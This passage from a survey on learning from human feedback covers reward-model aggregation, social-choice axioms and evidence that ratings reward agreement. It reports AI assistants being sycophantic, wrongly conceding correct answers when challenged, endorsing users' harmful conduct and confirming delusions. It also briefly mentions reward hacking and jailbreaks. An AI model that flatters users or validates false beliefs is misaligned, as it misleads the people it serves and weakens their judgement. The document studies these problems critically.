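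The researchers tested this on a public Anthropic dataset. Raters had chosen the more helpful response in half of its comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward models received no information about which criterion raters had used. The researchers then measured how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which trick a chatbot into producing harmful content. They also measured how often the models' scores matched raters' judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

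| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, low quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of values, low quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

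The method also detected the hidden instruction. In the mean-and-spread version, the response itself explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpful half and 77% for the harmless half, but only 53% for the two combined.

Both distributional models did worse on jailbreaks than the standard one until the researchers switched to the low quantile, so predicting a range was not enough by itself. The researchers also did not train a chatbot on these scores. The disagreement came from two sets of instructions, and this may be easier to detect than a difference in values. Using a low quantile is also a choice about whose view counts. In the contract example, it would favour B because 40% of raters put A last.

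### Unanimous and majority preferences

Social choice theorists often judge a voting rule by whether it satisfies basic requirements called axioms. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) apply two of them to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if a ranking matches the majority preference on every pair of responses, and the reward model can express that ranking, the scores must follow it.

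In the contract example, the majority ranking is A, B, C and the Borda ranking is B, A, C, so standard training fails the majority requirement. It respects the unanimous preference for B over C, and would respect every unanimous preference if each response's score could be set independently. But a real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters. Ge and colleagues study a reward that is a weighted sum of a response's features, and prove that fitting it with the Bradley-Terry loss, or any of a broad family of similar losses, can violate both the majority and unanimity requirements.

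A simplified version of their counterexample scores responses on detail and warmth. Response a has 2 units of detail and 1 of warmth, b has 1 of each, and c has neither. Sixty percent of the raters want both qualities but care three times as much about warmth, so they rank the responses a, b, c. The other 40% want less detail and do not care about warmth, so they rank them c, b, a. A fourth response, d, has very slightly less detail than c and very slightly more warmth. Both groups prefer d to c, the larger group for its warmth and the smaller for having less detail. But the groups disagree on every other pair, and those comparisons determine the weights. The best fit gives detail about twice the weight of warmth, so d scores below c.

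Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, specifically polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. Changing the data helps more. If the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly, and the two options in every comparison differ by the same amount, a weighted-sum reward model respects unanimity under some further assumptions, though it can still go against the majority.

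Ge and colleagues instead propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that could go there without violating a unanimous preference or the limits of the reward model, and picks the one with the most head-to-head wins. The rule satisfies both requirements, but it assumes that a weighted sum can express every rater's ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) drops that assumption and allows a small correction to each rated response's score. The first version of its method looks for the smallest total correction that satisfies both requirements. New responses have no correction, so a second version also penalises the weighted sum for each comparison it gets wrong without corrections. A heavier penalty reduces these errors but makes the corrections larger. On real deliberation data,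 the resulting weighted sum violated the requirements about 16% less often than a standard one.

With many raters, complete agreement is rare, so the unanimity failure may matter little in ordinary rating data. Hollender and Kraiczy consider it more relevant when a developer replaces raters with a few written principles. A response could then score higher than another despite being less helpful and more toxic.

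### How much average benefit training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average benefit can be lost when a method uses only comparisons. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method delivers. Benefits lie between 0 and 1. Each rater follows a personal Bradley-Terry model in which the score gap between two responses is s times the difference in their benefit to that rater. The parameter s measures how sharply raters distinguish between responses.

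Inconsistent choices are useful because they reveal something about strength of preference. In the example of X and Y, suppose s is 5. The 60% with a mild preference for X choose it only 73% of the time, while the others choose Y 99% of the time. X wins 44% of comparisons, so training correctly favours Y. At s = 20, the mild group chooses X 98% of the time. X wins 59% of comparisons, so training favours it, even though its average benefit is less than a third of Y's.

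Some loss is unavoidable. If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ) / (1 − e⁻ˢ)

which is about 5 at s = 10. To see why, suppose just under 5% of users value one response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining users value that response at 0 and every other at 0.01. Every pair then splits 50–50, so the comparisons cannot show which response is the special one, yet its average benefit is five times that of any other.

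Standard training has a weaker guarantee. Gölz and colleagues prove that, without a KL limit, its distortion is at most the square of this bound, or about 25 at s = 10, and that for large s it is at least about twice the unavoidable minimum.

A KL limit can make the loss grow exponentially with s. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, most comparisons set response a or b against a popular response c, which the reference model almost never produces. The limit prevents the policy from moving to c, so it has to choose between a and b. Most users get a little from a and nothing from b, while a tiny group loves b. Both usually lose to c, but b wins slightly more often because of that group, so it gets the higher score. Direct comparisons of a with b would have favoured a. They leave open whether losses this large can occur when the compared responses come from the reference model itself.

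A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the unavoidable minimum, with or without the KL limit. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons against any other permitted policy's responses, without using a single score. If one response beats every other, the policy always gives that response. If majorities prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P, it gives each of the three some of the time.

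This guarantee covers only the average user. In the contract example, Nash learning without a KL limit always gives A, which 40% of users rank last. Nash learning also needs more data, because an unrestricted preference model for ten responses has to estimate 45 separate win rates, while a reward model estimates only ten scores. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) argues that the resulting estimation errors can make preference models more prone to reward hacking, at least when a single score per response would have described the raters correctly. The distortion bounds describe worst cases, and a deployed system may lose much less.

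### Raters who rate strategically

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that existing methods for combining diverse raters lack this property. In one of their examples, one rater values only one feature, say speed, and another values only a second, say thoroughness. A balanced response offers 0.5 of each, and a hasty one offers 0.75 of speed and no thoroughness. With honest ratings, the balanced response wins with a total of 1 against the hasty one's 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike thoroughness as much as they like speed, the balanced response's total falls to 0.5 and the hasty one wins. The first rater's actual benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

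Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case with much greater damage, in which a single rater destroys almost all the benefit to the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including that rater, cares about.

However, the paper proves that with k raters, any fully strategyproof method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, or 1% with a hundred raters. The proof uses a classic result from voting theory that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Either kind of rule can lead to a disastrous outcome for the other voters.

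Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this worst case by assuming that the policy can adjust each feature of its responses independently. Their method estimates how much each rater values each feature and takes the median across raters, which an exaggerated report moves much less than it would move an average. The method allows for estimation error by planning for the worst plausible values. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons that rater makes, and the policy approaches the best one as raters and comparisons increase.

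But the method needs many ratings from each person and a record of who gave them, so occasional anonymous thumbs-up would not be enough. The proof also relies on the median being close to the average. The two are not close in the example of X and Y, because the median user mildly prefers X.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies another strategyproof method, random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and does what that rater wants. In the contract example, it gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. Lying can only get a rater a worse response when they are picked. The paper proves that one trained model can have the same expected effect on everyone as this lottery, so the developer does not need a separate model for each rater. But the lottery does not account for compromise or strength of preference.

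### Average, protect, personalise or bargain

Researchers disagree about what a system should aim for even when it knows everyone's true preferences. The example of X and Y shows why this choice matters. The table covers the case where the policy can mix the two responses and users would get nothing without the assistant.

| Aim | Share of X | Benefit to the 60% | Benefit to the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
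| Follow the majority | 100% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Maximise the average | 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Protect the worst-off group | 83% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Bargain | 60% | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Personalise | Each user's choice | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The main argument for averaging is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite it to justify using weighted sums of individual benefits. Harsanyi proved that if society's preferences meet the usual standards of rational choice under risk, and society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then society must rank outcomes by such a sum. The theorem provides no way to compare one person's benefit with another's. A policy that maximises the average can also leave 60% of users with nothing.

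Methods that protect the worst-off maximise the benefit to whichever group gains least. This prevents neglect, but a group that gains little from anything can dominate the policy. Here X takes up 83% of the responses because the first group benefits so little from each one. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that raters can manipulate this objective by lying. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a compromise that maximises the average benefit while limiting how much any person or group may lose.

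Aims like these require more information from each rater. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per rater cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to tell them apart.

Bargaining methods treat the policy as a deal between the raters. The best-known version, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without a deal. *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2026) notes that rescaling a person's benefits does not change which policy maximises this product, so nobody gains by claiming to care ten times as much. Under averaging, the same exaggeration by the 60% would switch the policy from Y to X. But the Nash solution resists exaggeration by ignoring strength of preference, so it would still give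 X 60% of the time if the 40% preferred Y only mildly.

The bargain also depends on what each side could get elsewhere. If the 40% could get a benefit of 0.5 from a rival assistant, the share of X would fall from 60% to 30%. Each side's attitude to risk also affects the bargain. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which a risk-neutral person and a risk-averse person divide a pie, and the Nash solution gives two-thirds to the risk-neutral person.

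Personalisation does best in the table because nobody has to compromise. It does not help with a single decision that affects many people, such as who receives a donated kidney. Halpern and colleagues warn that it can also narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. If a user rewards flattery, a personalised system has no ratings from less gullible people to offset that user's ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the more basic objection that annotators may not have stable preferences to personalise to.

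None of these aims automatically protects people who never rate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on an unrepresentative group of contractors does not express society's preferences. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to help write a letter to a tenant, and only the landlord rates the result. Averaging gives the tenant no weight, and a policy of protecting the worst-off covers only raters. Personalising could leave the tenant worse off than pooling ratings would, because the pool may include other tenants. In a bargain, someone would have to represent the tenant and decide what the tenant could expect without a deal. A limit on harm could protect the tenant directly, but the developer would have to estimate that harm from something other than the landlord's ratings.

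## What people's ratings reward: rating records and experiments with raters

The amplification formula assumes that raters already lean towards agreement, and only data can show whether real raters do. Some researchers have searched past ratings for features of the responses people preferred. Others have shown people responses that differ in a chosen respect, such as how far they side with the user, and compared the ratings. Most of this work trains no model, so it shows what earns a good rating but not what a system would learn from it.

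### Features that win comparisons

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five widely used assistants and found that all of them were sycophantic. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer. Developers had trained all five on human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the ratings.

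Researchers took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's public dataset and had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A feature counted as +1 if the first response had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if neither did. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model that used a weighted sum of these features as its score. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

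No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped. Even a six-point effect can grow substantially under optimisation. A response that wins 56% of otherwise equal comparisons because of one feature has a lead of 0.24 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If that feature is agreement with the user, the amplification formula implies that optimisation at β = 4 would raise a policy's rate of agreement from 20% to about 40%.

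This analysis can't show whether the raters were wrong to prefer agreement. Users are often right, and a response that confirms a user's belief matches the user's views whether the belief is true or false.

Tone also affects ratings. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports an experiment in which annotators rated responses generated to vary in assertiveness and complexity. The annotators preferred the more assertive responses. Assertiveness also distorted their judgements of errors, so having annotators check facts separately may not remove the bias. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. The study also provides preliminary evidence that training on such scores makes models disproportionately assertive.

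### Agreement with false claims

To isolate cases where agreement was wrong, Sharma, Tong and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each. To make the false answers persuasive, they generated 4,096 answers agreeing with the user for every misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. For each misconception, five crowd-workers without internet access then chose between this answer and one that corrected the user and explained the error. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

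These crowd-workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so their mistakes reflect how hard it is to recognise a well-written falsehood. The mistakes are weak evidence about people's wish to be told they are right.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in existing rating records. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowd-workers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena holds votes by real users of an open website, and Community Alignment holds choices by annotators in five countries. A language model graded each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and labelled the user's claim as valid, invalid, contested or one of four other types. In a check on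 299 responses, the grader matched the majority of human judges 92% of the time.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference is harmless, because raters should prefer a response that accepts a correct claim to one that disputes it. On valid factual claims, the gap in favour of the more agreeable response was 14.5% in HH-RLHF, 14.2% in Chatbot Arena and 4.1% in Community Alignment.

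For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4% in Chatbot Arena, 3.4% in HH-RLHF and −2.3% in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable response. When more depended on the user's claim, the overall gap rose from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data weaken the simple explanation that models learn flattery because annotators generally like agreement. That seems right for paid annotators. It is less reassuring about products, because voters on Chatbot Arena, the dataset most like a consumer app, had the strongest preference for agreement with bad moral claims. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses, so the difference may not be due to who the raters were. Even if most claims in a dataset are valid and raters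 reward agreement for good reasons, a model could still learn that agreement is rewarded in general.

### Thumbs-up for disempowering conversations

Conversations in which a chatbot could seriously harm someone are rare and private, and annotators seldom see them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for them among 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They define an interaction as disempowering if it makes the user's beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgements that are not authentically theirs, or leads them to act against their own values. Transcripts rarely show whether this happened, so the researchers mostly measure disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation is of a kind that could have such an effect.

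A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest on three dimensions, rating each as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table combines the paper's grading criteria with the frequencies from Anthropic's published summary of the study.

| Dimension | Moderate | Severe | How often moderate | How often severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
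| Beliefs | The AI validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The AI confirms delusions or fabricates information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user regularly has the AI decide what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

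Mild cases, such as leaving a minor factual error uncorrected, occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one dimension, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

The researchers took the ratings from a separate sample of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them. Conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than this baseline on all three dimensions, and the pattern was consistent across subjects.

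The ratings differed when the transcript showed signs that the potential had become real. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message in Claude's words and later said they regretted it. Cases like these earned far fewer thumbs-up than the baseline, as did cases where a user had adopted a value judgement that was not their own. But users who had come to believe something false, and had sometimes acted on it, still gave more thumbs-up than average. A rating given in hindsight can reflect a harm only if the rater has discovered it. The low ratings after regretted actions are also partly a product of the method, because those cases were often identified by the user's expression of regret.

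The higher ratings are hard to interpret. Users chose whether to rate, and were probably more likely to do so after an unusually good or bad conversation. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down covers a whole conversation and, like other unpaired ratings, doesn't show how the user would have rated a reply that pushed back. People who want a firm verdict may also be easier to please than people with a bug to fix, though this explanation is less likely because the pattern is consistent across subjects.

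Timing is another problem, because the baseline pools fourteen months. The monthly thumbs-up rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and conversations with disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. Those conversations therefore come disproportionately from months when users gave higher ratings overall, which could raise their average thumbs-up rate by up to four percentage points even if users had no preference for them.

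The grading adds some uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.5's grade was within one level of the human grade in over 95% of test cases, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, particularly when the comparison depends on the line between mild and moderate.

### How often models take the user's side

Random assignment avoids the bias that arises when people choose what to rate. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) reports three experiments that used it. The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorse what users have done or plan to do, counting explicit endorsements as a share of the answers that explicitly took a side.

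The first test used 3,027 requests for personal advice. Human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often on average. The second used 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest conduct, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47% of these. The third used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

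Cheng and colleagues summarise these results as the models affirming users 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, since a relative increase over the forum's rate of zero would be meaningless. The Reddit figure of 51% shows poor judgement of fault, but it does not show a lean towards the user, because a model that picked a side at random would have supported these posters half the time. The advice questions are better evidence because they include a human rate for comparison. However, the typical model took an explicit side in only 885 of its 3,027 answers, and the rate covers only those answers.

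### Experiments on personal conflicts

In the first two experiments, about 1,600 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the same forum. Forum users had blamed the poster in each one, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or criticised it. They then wrote a message to the other person and answered questions about the conflict and the reply. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

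The table gives the estimated effect of the endorsing reply, compared with the fault-finding one, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated author varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
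| Likelihood of using the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair combined answers to three questions, about apologising, acting to improve the situation, and changing one's own behaviour. It fell by 28%, 21% and 10% in the three experiments. Among participants whose reply had found fault with them, 75% apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person, compared with 50% of those whose reply had endorsed them.

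Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. Many called the endorsing chatbot objective, fair or honest. A warm tone did not change how far a reply swayed people's judgement of the dispute. Participants who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less but were swayed just as much, so labelling replies as AI-written would probably not protect users.

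A developer who collected these ratings would therefore have given the higher score to the replies that made people less willing to apologise. It is less clear how far the ratings reflect a taste for flattery, because both versions of the chatbot were one-sided. According to the preprint of the same paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version of GPT-4o in the live chat had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have marked the second version down for condemning them, and might have rated a balanced reply as highly as an endorsing one. The researchers left out a neutral condition because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

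The live chat also used deliberately ambiguous conflicts. In the imagined disputes, the forum had at least found the poster at fault, but nobody had established that the live-chat participants owed anyone an apology. Their lower willingness to apologise is harmful only in cases where they owed an apology. All participants lived in the United States.

### How much agreement people like

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) comes closer to the missing comparison. Its participants discussed topics with an AI that had one of four personas: default, objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. The objective persona scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, against 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. It scored 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic persona. Neither sycophantic persona differed significantly from the default on any of these measures.

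In that study, people liked the objective persona less than the default, but extra flattery did not raise approval, perhaps because the default was already agreeable enough to get most of the approval available. The odds of people becoming less confident in their opinions were about five times as high with the objective persona as with the default, which may partly explain why they liked it less. Conversations were about equally long under all four personas, at 3.3 to 3.6 exchanges, so a developer who inferred satisfaction from chat length would have missed the difference in approval.

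Heavy flattery can lower ratings. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated prepared replies to personal and workplace conflicts. The replies ranged across five levels, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Trust and perceived competence rose from critical replies to neutral or affirmative ones, then fell once the replies became sycophantic. Perceived warmth followed a similar pattern in most conditions.

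This result is compatible with that of Cheng and colleagues. If ratings rise with agreement up to a point and then fall, an endorsing reply can still be rated much higher than a condemning one. A system optimised on the average rating would then learn to give moderate validation, which is harder to recognise as a fault than gushing praise. But an average can hide users who respond differently. In the severe cases on Claude.ai, users repeatedly asked the model to confirm theories about surveillance or a divine mission, and it did so in capital letters. Ratings from people who read a prepared reply to someone else's conflict are a poor guide to how such users rate replies.

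It is also unclear how long the appeal of agreement lasts. Cheng and colleagues measured it after a single interaction. Sharma, McCain and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained AI use from 2025 (Kirk and colleagues; Luettgau and colleagues), neither of which found discernible long-term benefits for users' psychological health or well-being. These results don't show whether people still rate flattery highly after receiving it for weeks.

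### How much of the bias reaches the reward model

A bias in ratings can affect training through a reward model only if the reward model learns it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested for this in the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on the HH-RLHF comparisons. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that endorsed a misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

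The researchers also used this reward model for best-of-N selection among 4,096 answers from a model instructed to agree with the user. For the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect selector, which always picks a truthful answer when there is one, would have reduced this to about 25%.

When the answers came from a model without such instructions, selecting among them with the same reward model made them less likely to adopt a user's mistaken suggestion or repeat a user's error about who wrote a poem. Claude 2 also showed some sycophancy before its reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed to it. A correlation between biased ratings and a sycophantic assistant is therefore weak evidence that the ratings caused the sycophancy.

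Sharma, McCain and colleagues ran a comparable test on a newer reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. Selecting the replies that the reward model scored highest did not much change the share that were disempowering. Based on the raw thumbs-up ratings, one would have expected an increase.

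One of their examples shows how debatable the label can be. A user with a report due at five o'clock had not eaten by one, felt unable to think, and asked the assistant to decide what to do next. The reward model gave 0.84 to a reply that ordered the user to eat and then work for 45 minutes, and −0.14 to a reply that gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user. The grader labelled the first reply disempowering, though many people would consider it more helpful. The researchers also found that the grader sometimes labelled replies with identical advice differently because only one included a phrase such as "you know best".

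Cheng and colleagues write that optimisation for user satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards appeasement. Their experiments establish that the incentive exists, but involved no training and so don't establish its effect on models. In Anthropic's two tests, the reward models passed on only part of the bias in people's ratings. A developer who trained directly on thumbs-up ratings, without other signals to offset the bias, might pass on more of it.

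## Data on how far raters disagree

The biases described so far are averages over many raters. Two people who compare the same pair of responses often choose differently, and paid annotators do so on roughly a quarter to a third of comparisons. The effect on training depends on why raters disagree, because random mistakes cancel out as ratings accumulate but lasting differences in what people want do not.

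### Agreement rates

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the judgements of screened annotators, who agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A second group, who had taken no screening test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd-workers. Anthropic had selected those workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model.

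Later datasets show similar rates. In *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, four people judged each pair of responses and agreed 67% of the time on average. Agreement ranged from about 60% to 74% across eleven kinds of task. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports 70% agreement on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness.

Raw agreement overstates how far raters share a judgement, because two people who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

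κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa statistic (κ) measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose two raters agree on 73 of 100 comparisons, and each picks the first response half the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so κ is 0.46. If they instead check single responses for safety and each passes 90% of them, they would agree on 82% by chance, so an observed rate of 86% gives a κ of only 0.22. Chance agreement also tends to fall when there are more options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with hired labellers on 46% of summarisation tasks. Guessing would have produced 25% agreement, so κ is higher than in the safety example but still only 0.28.

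Neither statistic identifies the source of disagreement. An agreement rate of 73% could mean that every rater picks the better response 84% of the time. It could also mean that raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. Or it could mean that 84% of raters want one kind of answer and 16% consistently want the opposite.

Pooling several ratings can partly test whether raters disagree because of random slips or because they want different things. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), single labels matched the researchers' choices 72% of the time, and the majority of three labels matched them 77% of the time. If all the disagreement came from random slips, which labelers and researchers were equally likely to make, the second figure would be about 78%. The data fit that explanation well, but they would fit equally well if about 17% of people consistently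 wanted a different kind of summary, because majority votes would usually go against them.

### Why raters disagree

To find out why raters disagree, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual ratings behind two datasets previously released only with combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four people who could call a preference slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. Its creators had left the pairs with the most disagreement out of their main release.

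The researchers counted a pair as contested if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every rater had called it a tie or had only a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. Weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of contested pairs and recorded why the raters disagreed. The table gives the main causes, which overlap because one pair can have several.

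| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |

Most of these causes are differences in what people wanted, not mistakes by raters. Classifying the causes took judgement, and the researchers agreed only moderately, with a κ of just under 0.6. Length is the most common cause in both datasets. Earlier studies had found that raters favour longer answers on average, so a policy that pads its answers can raise its average rating while annoying a large minority.

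Some disagreement arises because raters have to weigh several criteria at once. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd-workers who gave one overall preference agreed 61.7% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety. Expertise does not necessarily reduce disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental-health experts who rated AI answers disagreed because they followed different clinical philosophies.

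### How reward models score contested pairs

A majority label is the same whether the vote was unanimous or three to one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained some Bradley-Terry reward models on majority labels and others on every individual label. For the models trained on MultiPref, the table shows average confidence in the higher-scored response.

| Type of pair | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every label |
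|---|---|---|
| No rater opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% |
| Most raters called it a tie | 66% | 58% |
| Contested | 80% | 66% |
| Contested, with significant preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% |

The reward model trained on majority labels was as confident about contested pairs as about agreed ones. Training on every label lowered confidence overall, but no more for contested pairs than for agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, the reward models were three or four percentage points less confident about contested pairs. These are averages over small groups of 69 to 298 pairs.

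Such confidence strongly affects training. A confidence of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and with τ at 0.25, training multiplies the preferred response's odds by about 250. If raters were evenly split, an accurate score would leave the odds unchanged.

Replacing human raters with a language model does not solve the problem. A model judge that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested on MultiPref picked a winner about as often when human raters disagreed (74% of pairs) as when they agreed (73%). When raters disagreed about whether an assistant should comply with a request or refuse, the judge favoured compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%.

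### Differences between people and countries

Most rating data come from small groups of annotators. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider sample of 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries. Participants completed a survey about their background and values, then held up to six conversations, some about their values or a controversial subject and some about anything they liked. Up to four language models from a pool of 21 answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a sliding scale recorded as 1 to 100.

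Model rankings depended on who was rating and what they discussed. Mistral-7b rose seven places among participants in Africa, while llama-7b fell seven places in Asia. Zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects but not in open conversation, and claude-2 did the reverse. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because the researchers found that rankings based on 100 people were already very noisy. Participants also chose their own subjects, so people in different regions were partly rating answers to different questions. But raters still disagreed when they had asked the same thing, such as whether God exists.

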